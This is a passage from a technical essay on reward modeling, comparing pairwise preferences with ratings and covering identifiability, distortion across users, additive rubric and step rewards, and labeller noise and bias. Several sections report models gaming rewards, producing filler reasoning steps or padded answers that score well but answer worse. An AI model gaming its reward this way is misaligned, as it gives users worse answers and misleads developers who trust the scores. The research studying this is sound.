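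*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) takes the opposite view, that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough when a developer generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the best. It is also enough when training has no penalty for differing from the earlier model, provided the model can give its best response to every prompt. It stops being enough when improving one answer requires making another worse.

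### The missing information is the size of the differences

Whitfill and Slocum also show exactly how much of the reward function matters. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all models the same way if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The constant b can be different for every prompt x, but the scale a has to be the same for all of them.

Suppose model 1 gets a reward of 12 for its dose answer and 5 for its poem, while model 2 gets 2 and 6. Their totals are 17 and 8. Adding 100 to the reward of both poems gives 117 and 108, so model 1 is still ahead by 9. Multiplying both poem rewards by 20 instead gives 112 and 122, which puts model 2 ahead.

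*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons also leave b(x) undetermined. This is harmless because choosing between models depends on the gaps between responses, not on b(x). Those gaps must be measured in the same unit on every prompt.

A single verified rating on a prompt gives the level of one response's reward, which doesn't help with the trade-off. A developer can learn the gap between two responses by getting verified ratings of both, or a single rating of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. A developer who rates only one response per prompt, to cover as many prompts as possible, may learn little about the gaps unless the reward model can estimate the other response's score from similar prompts.

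Labellers can also provide this information without giving numbers. The theorem covers comparisons of responses to the same prompt, but a labeller could also compare improvements across prompts, by answering questions such as "Does correcting the dose matter more than improving the poem?" In the two-prompt example, one such answer settles the choice. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gets this kind of information without asking for it, by ranking comparisons by how quickly each labeller answered, on the ground that people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are faster than others, it compares answer times only within groups, such as the answers of one labeller. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data as that model used.

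### Whether choice frequencies supply the amounts

The theorem assumes error-free labels, but real labellers disagree, and under the Bradley–Terry model the rate of disagreement reveals the size of the gap. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn this into a general method:

1. Choose one response as a fixed reference.
2. When training needs the reward of a new response, have people compare it with the reference many times.
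3. Convert the share of wins into a reward gap.
4. Stop asking about a response once all the reward functions that fit the answers so far nearly agree on it.

With these estimates, an ordinary reinforcement learning method finds a nearly optimal policy (a rule for choosing responses) with no more practice than it would need with true rewards. But Wang and colleagues assume that they know the function linking gaps to choice probabilities and that its slope never gets too close to zero. They prove that without these assumptions, comparisons may not identify the best policy. One of their counterexamples is a labeller who never makes a mistake, which is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's result.

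The simplest practical difficulty is that most datasets don't measure frequencies directly because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. If answers with a spelling mistake lose 95% of the time across thousands of prompts, the model can learn a reward gap of about 3 without seeing any pair twice. How well this works depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

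Large gaps are also hard to tell apart. The worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons if the gap is 5, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10. After 100 unanimous comparisons, a developer would have little idea which gap is correct. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two pairs in which the better response wins nearly every time. In one pair the worse response has an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other it contains dangerous medical advice.

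Even unlimited comparisons might not separate those two cases. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that judgements are equally noisy on every prompt, but people may spot a misspelt word almost infallibly and be much less sure about a medical claim. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let each prompt have its own noise level q:

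P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

The choice frequencies then determine only the gap divided by q. A spelling mistake that creates a gap of 0.2, with noise of 0.04, gives a ratio of 5, and so does a medical error that creates a gap of 100, with noise of 20. Labellers would choose the better response 99.3% of the time in both cases. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would in effect rescale each prompt's rewards by a different factor, which the uniqueness theorem rules out.

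HelpSteer3, a public set of preference labels, gives some idea of how quickly frequencies stop being informative. Several people judged each pair of responses and rated how strongly they preferred one, from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one person's judgement at a time and kept the cases where all the others preferred the same response.

| Average strength reported by the others | Judgements set aside | Share that agreed with the others |
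|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The strength ratings distinguish middling preferences from strong ones, but agreement only distinguishes slight preferences from stronger ones. Keeping only the unanimous cases raises these percentages. Perfect agreement over thousands of judgements is surprising, and the dataset's makers may have removed some disagreements before releasing it.

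In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing A is A's utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Utilities of 2 and 1 then give the same 67% as utilities of 200 and 100, so comparisons can't show that one prompt matters a hundred times more than another. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can be of order S for this version. Choice frequencies can therefore show the size of utility differences only if the developer knows how noise relates to importance on each prompt, which comparisons alone can't confirm.

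### Averaging over people who disagree

The discussion so far has covered only the developer's preferences, but most AI systems serve many people. A natural goal is to maximize their average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives the classic justification, a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's choices between gambles follow expected utility, that society's choices do too, and that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Under these conditions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

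Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how close training on comparisons comes to this goal. Each person in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more consistent people's choices are. Distortion measures the loss:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

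Each method's score is its distortion in the worst possible population, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means people get a third of the utility they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and there are many responses, one of which is special. About 20% of people value the special response at 1 and the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. When people compare the special response with another, nearly everyone in the minority chooses it, but so do 38% of the majority, because they only weakly prefer the other response. Overall, the special response wins 50% of the time.

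The other responses also tie with each other, so every comparison splits evenly, and no method can find the special response except by luck. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest, a distortion of about 2.5.

In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons does worse than this in the worst case. Without a penalty for straying from the earlier model, Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most the square of this bound, and for large β it is at least about β.

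| β | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a reward model, without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With the penalty, a reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses, which for β = 5 could have these utilities:

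| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose almost all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 3.6% of the time, mostly because of the small minority, while A beats C only 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore gives B a higher reward than A. This would do no harm if training could move the language model to C, but suppose the earlier model almost never produces C and the penalty prevents a large change. Training then favours B over A, although A has more than six times B's average utility. About 71% of people would choose A over B, but the developer has collected very few comparisons between the two.

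Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit rewards, avoids this problem. It searches for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other policy within the allowed distance of the earlier model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion stays within the bound in the third column of the first table, with or without the penalty. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for a similar guarantee for several overlapping groups of users at once, in systems that have some information about each user.

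The right data would help more than a better method. If each person compared the same pairs many times, we could infer their utilities up to a constant from their answers, and the distortion could fall to 1. Ratings would achieve the same result with much less effort. Averaging people's ratings directly estimates their average utility, so in the coin-toss example the special response would have an average rating of 0.20 and stand out. This assumes that people use the rating scale in the same way, which nobody can check from the ratings alone.

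### When adding across prompts is itself a mistake

Better measurements of the gaps wouldn't help if a sum were the wrong way to combine them. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's preferences fit a sum over prompts exactly when they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a developer who prefers model M to model N must also prefer a mixture of M and any third model to the same mixture with N in place of M. A mixture behaves like one of its two models with some probability and like the other otherwise.

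This sounds harmless, but it rules out caring about consistency between prompts. Suppose two users ask for the same recipe, and the developer wants both to get grams or both to get cups. Consider four models:

- GG gives both users grams.
- CC gives both users cups.
- GC gives the first user grams and the second cups.
- CG gives the first user cups and the second grams.

The developer prefers GG to GC, and CC to CG. By the independence axiom, they should then prefer an equal mixture of GG and CC to an equal mixture of GC and CG. But this framework describes a model only by its response probabilities on each prompt. Both mixtures give each user grams half of the time, so they are the same model and the developer can't prefer one to the other. No rewards for the separate answers could represent the developer's original preferences, and neither comparisons nor ratings of one answer at a time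 would reveal them.

A developer's preferences conflict with the axiom when the harm from one answer depends on what the model says elsewhere. For example, the developer might tolerate a single offensive reply but not a pattern of them aimed at one group. A strong fear of rare disasters doesn't conflict with the axiom, because the developer can give a dangerous answer a very low reward.

### Two faults that are worse together

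Adding up rewards across the parts of a response requires a much stronger assumption, that each part is worth the same whatever the rest contains. This assumption can fail. Suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a child, and the response might give too high a dose, leave out the symptoms of an overdose, or both. Leaving out the symptoms is worse when the dose is too high, because the parent is then more likely to need them.

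| Response | True value | Value from adding up the faults |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 10 | 10 |
| Dose too high | 7 | 7 |
| Symptoms missing | 9 | 9 |
| Both faults | 1 | 6 |

A response loses 3 points for the wrong dose and 1 for the missing symptoms, so adding them gives a loss of 4 when both faults occur. The true loss is 9, because a parent who gives too much and doesn't know the warning signs may not get help in time. In auction terms, the correct dose and the list of symptoms are partial substitutes. Changing the weights can't solve the problem, because even the best-fitting additive scores are wrong by 1.25 points on each of the four responses.

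Suppose a developer is choosing between two models. Model 1 makes exactly one of the two faults in every answer. Model 2 makes both faults in half of its answers and neither in the rest. Each fault appears in half of each model's answers, so the additive score averages 8 for both models. The true averages are 8 for model 1 and 5.5 for model 2.

Parts can also be complements. In a mathematical proof, the correct steps are worth little if one essential step is wrong.

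### Adding up steps

Some developers train models to reason by scoring each reasoning step and adding up the scores. In the *Stop Summation* (2025) experiments, steps that merely looked like thinking earned high scores, so the model learned to produce more of them and make fewer attempts at a solution. In one run with doubled step rewards, training collapsed after 365 training steps.

The proposed remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. Suppose one solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two steps that each score 0.9. Adding the scores ranks the first solution higher (2.8 against 1.8), while taking the minimum ranks the second higher (0.9 against 0.1). The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that good steps can then no longer compensate for a wrong one. Scoring by the worst step suits proofs,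 but it may be too harsh on a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video using software tools, and rewarded both the quality of its steps and the final result. When the weight on the steps stayed fixed, step scores kept rising, but the results got worse after the 30th update. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before finishing the job. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 solved this, and the model averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task. Training on results alone scored 0.559, so the step scores improved the final results only slightly.

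### Adding up rubric items

A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a good response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn one into a reward. An AI judge can check each criterion separately, and a program then computes the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Or the judge can read the whole list and give the response a single score.

The usual method is a weighted sum, which lets minor criteria outweigh an essential one. With ten equally weighted criteria, a response that misses the only essential one can still score 90%, while a response that meets it and seven others scores 80%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) adds that overlapping criteria reward the same content several times. Equal weights also don't ensure equal influence, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). If a judge gives 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 or 0.4 on another,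 the first affects the total four times as much.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether adding up rewards itself causes harm. The researchers trained a small language model on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right. An AI judge gave both scores.

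| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter limit on answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if every item holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

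Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In tests on the untrained model's answers, mentioning one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, which may explain these results.

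Changing the weights didn't help, as expected from the dose example. Scoring the list as a whole, with the same criteria, recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Adding up scores therefore explains a substantial part of the loss but not all of it, since every version trained with reinforcement learning on these rubrics still scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject, with appropriateness falling by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rising by 16 in writing.

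*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to conflict with this, because it found that with the criteria fixed, neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria brought consistent improvements. But both alternatives still combined weighted scores for separate criteria. The paper also used rubrics to evaluate responses, not to train a model that could learn to exploit them.

Other designs build in particular interactions between criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts scores using a graph of which criteria depend on others. Both work only as well as their description of the interactions. If the correct dose were essential in the medicine example, the first design would give zero both to a response worth 7 and to the one worth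 1.

### When to rate the whole response

A labeller who rates the complete medicine answer can give it a 1 when both faults are present, without anyone having to specify how the faults interact. Comparisons of complete answers also require no assumption about how the parts combine, and neither does an ordinary reward model, which gives one number to a whole response.

This works only if the labeller can take in everything that matters. In the science experiments from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving one score for the whole list of criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11 points lost, apparently because the criteria required detailed derivations and the judge had too much to check at once. Rewriting the criteria as a few broader requirements recovered 7.5 points. A tired labeller reading a long answer might have similar trouble, or might just count the faults, in which case the judgement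 is a sum again.

The item being rated also has to contain all the parts that interact. If an early mistake by an AI agent ruins its later work, the labeller should rate the whole task rather than each action. Wang and colleagues' method allows this because it can use comparisons of complete sequences of actions whose reward isn't a sum over steps. But a rating of one complete response can't capture a preference for consistency between answers to different users.

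Whole-response scores can also leave training with fewer differences in reward to learn from. One version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combined all the criteria into a single requirement that a response either met or failed. The training method learns from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same prompt, and in about two thirds of the groups every response got the same reward. Appropriateness was as good as with several broad requirements, but coverage was slightly lower, at 33.5 compared with 35.0. A graded rating of the whole response would produce fewer ties.

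## Error bounds for many noisy comparisons and few ratings

A developer who pays for verification can rate only a small share of the responses. But if comparisons have already put the responses in order, each rated response also gives information about those ranked near it. *Regression with Comparisons* (Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method based on this idea, called Ranking-Regression, and bounds its error. In this section, m is the number of ratings, n is the number of ranked responses, and d is the number of features that describe a response, such as its length.

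### Ranking-Regression on six responses

The method has five steps:

1. Use comparisons to rank all the responses from worst to best.
2. Rate a few of them, chosen at random.
3. Smooth the ratings so that they never fall as the ranking rises. This step, isotonic regression, finds the values in the right order that lie closest to the ratings, measured by the total squared difference.
4. Give each unrated response the smoothed value of the nearest rated response below it.
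5. To score a new response, find the most similar response in the ranking and copy its value.

Suppose comparisons have ranked six responses correctly, and labellers rate three of them with some error:

| Response | True reward | Rating | Smoothed rating | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | | | 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 6 | | | 6.5 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
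| F (best) | 9 | | | 6.5 |

E ranks above C but has a lower rating, so smoothing replaces both ratings with their average. The ranking thus partly corrects the ratings, halving the total squared error on the two responses from 4 + 1 = 5 to 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5.

The largest remaining error is on F, the best response, because nobody rated it and its value comes from a lower-ranked response. With many ratings, the gaps between rated neighbours are small, but with few, it makes sense to rate the top of the ranking as well as a random sample. Training pushes a language model towards the highest rewards, so errors there matter more than their weight in an average over all responses.

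The method also needs a single ranking of all the responses. Labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt, which gives a separate ranking for each prompt. To combine these rankings, they would have to judge whether one response answers its prompt better than another response answers a different prompt.

### What each term of the bound means

Xu and colleagues assume that similar responses have similar rewards, that rewards stay within a fixed range, and that rating errors are independent and average zero. If the ranking is perfect, the average squared error on a new response is then at most about

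m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d)

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the calculations below set the constants to 1.

The first term comes from having few, noisy ratings. Suppose the rewards lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer estimates each one by averaging the k nearest ratings in the ranking. If a single rating has a squared error of 1 on average, averaging reduces this to 1/k. But the rewards of the k responses differ by up to about k/m, which adds a squared error of up to (k/m)². With m = 1,000 ratings, choosing k = 100 makes each of these errors 0.01, which is 1,000^(−2/3). Isotonic regression achieves the same rate without requiring a choice of k.

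The second term comes from step 5. With n responses scattered over d features, the nearest one to a new response is typically about n^(−1/d) away. The two responses' rewards can differ by an amount proportional to that distance, and squaring the difference gives n^(−2/d).

With ratings alone, the error would shrink only as m^(−2/(d+2)). For eight features, 1,000 ratings would leave an error of about 0.25, and reaching 0.01 would take 10 billion. With a ranking, 1,000 ratings bring the first term down to 0.01 however many features there are, but bringing the second term down to 0.01 still takes 100 million ranked responses for eight features. Having many features therefore still requires a lot of data, but mostly in the form of comparisons, which are cheaper to collect than ratings.

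This is a serious limitation for language models, which represent each response internally with thousands of features. With 1,000 features, even a billion ranked responses would leave the second term at 0.96. The guarantee is useful only if the reward depends on few features or has a simpler form. Xu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on either term by more than constants and logarithmic factors.

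Their simulations were more encouraging. With eight features and 1,000 perfectly ranked items, about 50 noisy ratings gave predictions nearly as good as those from 1,000 perfect ratings.

### When the ranking has errors

If the ranking puts a share ν of all pairs in the wrong order, the bound becomes

m^(−2/3) + √ν + n^(−2/d)

Because of the square root, a small ranking error can cause a much larger error in the values. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, half worth 0 and half worth 1, and the ranking places 71 of the good ones just below 71 of the bad ones. This misorders 71 × 71 = 5,041 of the 499,500 pairs, or about 1%, but it puts 142 responses on the wrong side of the boundary between good and bad. If each response gets the value its position implies, the average squared error is 0.142.

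With ν = 0.01, the ranking term is 0.1. If there are enough ranked responses to ignore the last term, the bound is as follows:

| Ratings | Rating term | Ranking term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The two terms are equal at about 32 ratings. Increasing the number of ratings to 1,000 reduces the bound only from 0.20 to 0.11, and no number of ratings can bring it below 0.10. Improving the ranking until only 0.25% of pairs are misordered would help about as much as going from 32 ratings to 100.

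The bound shows that a slightly wrong ranking causes only limited harm, but not that a developer should stop at 32 ratings. It caps the error for any reward function that meets the assumptions, and the actual error may always be smaller. If the constant on the ranking term were a tenth as big, the terms would be equal at 1,000 ratings instead. The square root may also be pessimistic. Xu and colleagues proved only that some error of order ν², which is 0.0001 here, is unavoidable. If that were the true rate, ranking errors wouldn't become the main limit until about a million ratings.

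A bad enough ranking makes predictions worse than using ratings alone. With ν = 0.01, the error from ratings alone would match the ranking term after 100 ratings if there are two features, and after 100,000 if there are eight. Xu and colleagues suggest holding back some ratings, predicting them with and without the ranking, and keeping whichever method does better. In their simulation with 100 ratings, one version of Ranking-Regression lost its advantage when the noise in the ranking was about as large as the spread of the rewards. With only ten ratings, it kept its advantage at higher noise levels.

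### Errors that average out

The share ν is the fraction of pairs misordered in the final ranking, which can be much lower than the error rate of individual comparisons. If errors are independent and each comparison's chance of being right exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin, a sorting algorithm by Braverman and Mossel produces a ranking in which the number of misordered pairs grows only in proportion to n. The total number of pairs grows with n², so ν shrinks towards zero as n grows. With 10,000 responses and a proportionality constant of 1, ν would be 0.0001 and the ranking term 0.01. The algorithm needs only about n log n comparisons if it can choose each one based on earlier results.

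Labellers who are wrong 30% of the time can therefore produce a very accurate ranking, as long as their errors are independent. The Bradley–Terry model violates the other condition, because under it labellers choose almost at random between items of nearly equal value, but misordering such items does little harm. Only errors that most labellers share keep ν large.

### Linear rewards

Far fewer labels are needed if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Error-free comparisons can then reveal the weights up to a common factor, so ratings only have to determine that factor. For example, weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity produce the same comparisons as weights of 6 and 2.

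Xu and colleagues first estimate the relative weights from comparisons, which gives each response a provisional score. They then find the multiplier that best fits the ratings. If three responses have provisional scores of 1, 2 and 3 and ratings of 2, 5 and 6, the multiplier is

(1×2 + 2×5 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 30/14 ≈ 2.1

If comparisons are accurate and an algorithm chooses them well, the average squared error is at most about

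1/m + exp(−n/d)

where n now counts comparisons. With 50 features, 100 ratings and 230 comparisons give a bound of 0.02. Ratings alone have an error of about d/m, so they would need 2,500. Choosing the comparisons well is important, because with random pairs the second term is d/n, and the developer would need 5,000 comparisons instead of 230. If labellers misjudge a share ν of pairs, the bound gains a further ν².

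Linearity also avoids part of Whitfill and Slocum's problem of comparing gaps on different prompts. If the same weights apply to every prompt, comparisons about medicine doses and about poems all help to estimate those weights, which determine the relative sizes of all the gaps. But this depends on the linearity assumption, which the medicine answer with two interacting faults would violate unless one of the features recorded that both faults were present.

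### When comparing beats scoring

Ranking-Regression uses comparisons only to order the items, so it needs ratings to estimate their numerical values. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) instead infer the values from how often people disagree, as the Bradley–Terry model does. They then examine whether comparisons or ratings give better estimates.

Suppose a developer has k responses and can afford N answers. Each response gets the same number of ratings, or each pair gets the same number of comparisons. Rating errors have standard deviation s, and the errors in the differences that labellers perceive have standard deviation t. In the worst case, the best possible estimates have these average squared errors per response:

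- from ratings: s² × k/N
- from comparisons: c × t² × k/N, where c depends on the range of the rewards relative to t

Both error bounds contain the factor k/N, so the choice between comparisons and ratings depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the number of responses or answers. If ratings cost more, N is smaller for ratings, which favours comparisons.

The theorem only gives limits on c, and they are far apart. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and t = 1, c could be anywhere from about 0.00002 to 10,000. Rating errors must therefore be more than about 100 times as large as comparison errors before the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better, and less than 0.4% as large before it guarantees that ratings do better. Most real cases fall between these limits. Shah and colleagues suggest starting with a few items whose true values are known and measuring the noise in both kinds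 of answer, which is one use for a small set of verified ratings. In their own crowd experiments, and in those of Xu and colleagues, comparisons were less error-prone than ratings on most tasks.

The error also depends on which pairs labellers compare. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues show that comparing every response with one fixed reference gives the same worst-case error as comparing all pairs equally often, up to a constant factor. Comparing each response only with the next one in a chain lets errors add up, so for 100 responses the worst-case error is larger by a factor of around 100 or more. If the fixed reference has a verified rating, that rating sets the zero point, which comparisons alone cannot determine.

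### Learning only whether a response is acceptable

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which responses are good enough. If comparisons have correctly sorted 1,000 responses, binary search finds the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones in about ten checks. Estimating every reward to within a squared error of 0.01 would take about 1,000 ratings, according to the earlier bound.

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) shows that a complete sort may be unnecessary. Suppose two features describe each response, and a straight line separates the acceptable responses from the rest. In each round, the algorithm picks 30 unlabelled responses at random and asks whether each is acceptable. It then uses comparisons to find the one closest to the line on each side. The positions of these responses and their neighbours determine the labels of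 many others geometrically, without further questions. Each round has at least a 50% chance of labelling at least half of the remaining responses, so labelling a million responses takes no more than about 2,400 questions on average.

With three or more features, the number of questions needed is again proportional to n in the worst case. Comparisons still reduce that number if no response lies too close to the boundary, or if the features take only a limited range of values. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible responses, and without comparisons all of them might need labels. With both labels and comparisons, the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

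Kane and colleagues assume error-free answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, allow errors in both comparisons and labels. They sort the responses, divide the sorted list into groups, and find the boundary by binary search, taking a majority vote among a few labels in each group they check. With ten groups and five labels per group, this takes at most 20 labels. The number of labels doesn't grow with the number of features, but the comparisons have to be accurate. To misclassify at most a share ε of responses, the method can tolerate wrong comparisons across the boundary on only about ε² of pairs. For example, a limit of 10% of responses allows such errors on about 1% of pairs. This is the same square-root relationship as in the example with 142 misplaced responses.

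### Labellers who overlook what matters

More comparisons are no cure for errors that labellers share. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models labellers who don't notice everything:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true reward gap)

The default is a bias towards one response for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its position on the screen. Attention is 1 when labellers take in everything relevant and 0 when they completely miss the difference between the responses.

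Low attention has the same effect as high noise in Khorasani and colleagues' model, because it makes a large gap look small. Labellers choose the better response 52.5% of the time whether the gap is 0.1 and attention is 1, or the gap is 2 and attention is 0.05. A fluent answer with a subtle but dangerous mistake might produce a nearly even split despite a large gap.

If attention differs between pairs on the same prompt, even the order can go wrong. One of Xing's examples has three responses worth 2, 1 and 0, and is shown here with specific numbers:

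| Pair | True gap | Attention | How often labellers choose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 73% |

The majority is right about every pair. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives rewards of 0.52 to A, 0.63 to B and 0 to C, so it ranks B first. This happens because B's clear win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions reduces the uncertainty in these rewards but does not correct the ranking.

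A method that ranks by majorities would get this order right, because A beats both of the others. Ranking-Regression could therefore succeed here if it took its ranking from majorities and the amounts from ratings, but it would need many comparisons. To identify the better response with at most a 5% risk of error when the gap is 1, a developer needs at least 4 comparisons at full attention and at least 325 when attention is 0.1, while no number of comparisons is enough when attention is zero.

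In this example, the comparisons alone show that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit. Under the model, the log-odds of A over C should equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. That sum is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, but the actual log-odds of A over C are 0.2. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. The mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it could also come from combining votes on different prompts by different people.

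Comparisons alone don't reveal a consistent bias. Suppose a plain, accurate answer is worth 2 and a polished, flawed one is worth 1, but labellers add 1.5 for polish. They then choose exactly as if the rewards were 2 and 2.5. A Bradley–Terry model fits their choices perfectly, however many responses they compare, and ranks the flawed answer first.

Other measurements, such as response times, can sometimes help. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but response times carried some. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This supports the idea behind *ResponseRank*, although judging angles is much simpler than judging long answers.

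### Labellers who differ in reliability

Some labellers are careless, and a few may answer dishonestly. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each labeller a reliability β between −1 and 1:

P(this labeller prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

A labeller with β = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 tends to pick the worse response. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and the labellers' reliabilities, so labellers who often contradict the estimated rewards get less weight.

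As in the models with varying noise or attention, comparisons alone don't determine the scale of the rewards. Here they don't determine the direction either, because reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. In principle, the data can't show whether most labellers are honest or most are picking the worse response. One pair with a known answer would settle this if labellers had compared it often enough. Two verified ratings would set the scale. If the fitted rewards of two responses are 1 apart and their verified ratings are 3 apart, the developer can multiply every reward by 3.

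The gains on real data were small. On 250,249 comparisons of which of two faces looked older, the new method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed poor labellers by testing them on pairs with large age differences, which left less room for improvement. On a smaller set of comparisons of reading difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The advantage was much larger when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all labellers, because the ordinary model became much less accurate while the models that estimate reliability lost less accuracy.

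The usual alternative is to test labellers on questions with known answers. With 20 two-way questions and a pass mark of 14, someone answering at random passes about 6% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time passes 91% of the time. Shejole and colleagues object that such tests cost money and that known answers aren't always available. But a developer who is already paying for verified ratings has known answers and can use them to test every labeller.

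Neither approach reliably protects against a blind spot that all labellers share. If the labellers all prefer polished answers, they will agree with each other, and the algorithm will rate them as reliable. A test will catch the problem only if it includes pairs in which the polished answer is worse.

### Checking the ranking with verified ratings

Ratings can reveal a shared bias by contradicting the ranking. If 32 items in one ranking have verified ratings, there are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs to check. If 1% of all pairs are in the wrong order, about five of these should conflict with the ranking. A few ratings can therefore give a rough estimate of ν, if they are accurate enough that conflicts come from errors in the ranking.

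Isotonic regression would hide these conflicts. In the six-response example, it averaged C's rating of 7 and E's rating of 6, which assumes that the ranking was right and the ratings were wrong. If an expert had verified both ratings, it would make more sense to conclude that the ratings were right and the ranking was wrong. A developer using verified ratings should count the conflicts before smoothing them away, and check whether the responses that the ranking overvalues have something in common.

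Correcting a bias is easy if it has a simple form. If labellers overvalue length, a few dozen verified ratings may be enough to estimate by how much, and the developer can subtract that amount everywhere. Xu and colleagues did something similar in their linear experiments, where predictions improved when they used the ratings to adjust the weight of every feature rather than only the overall scale. But if labellers make different mistakes on every kind of response, correcting them is about as hard as learning the rewards from ratings alone.

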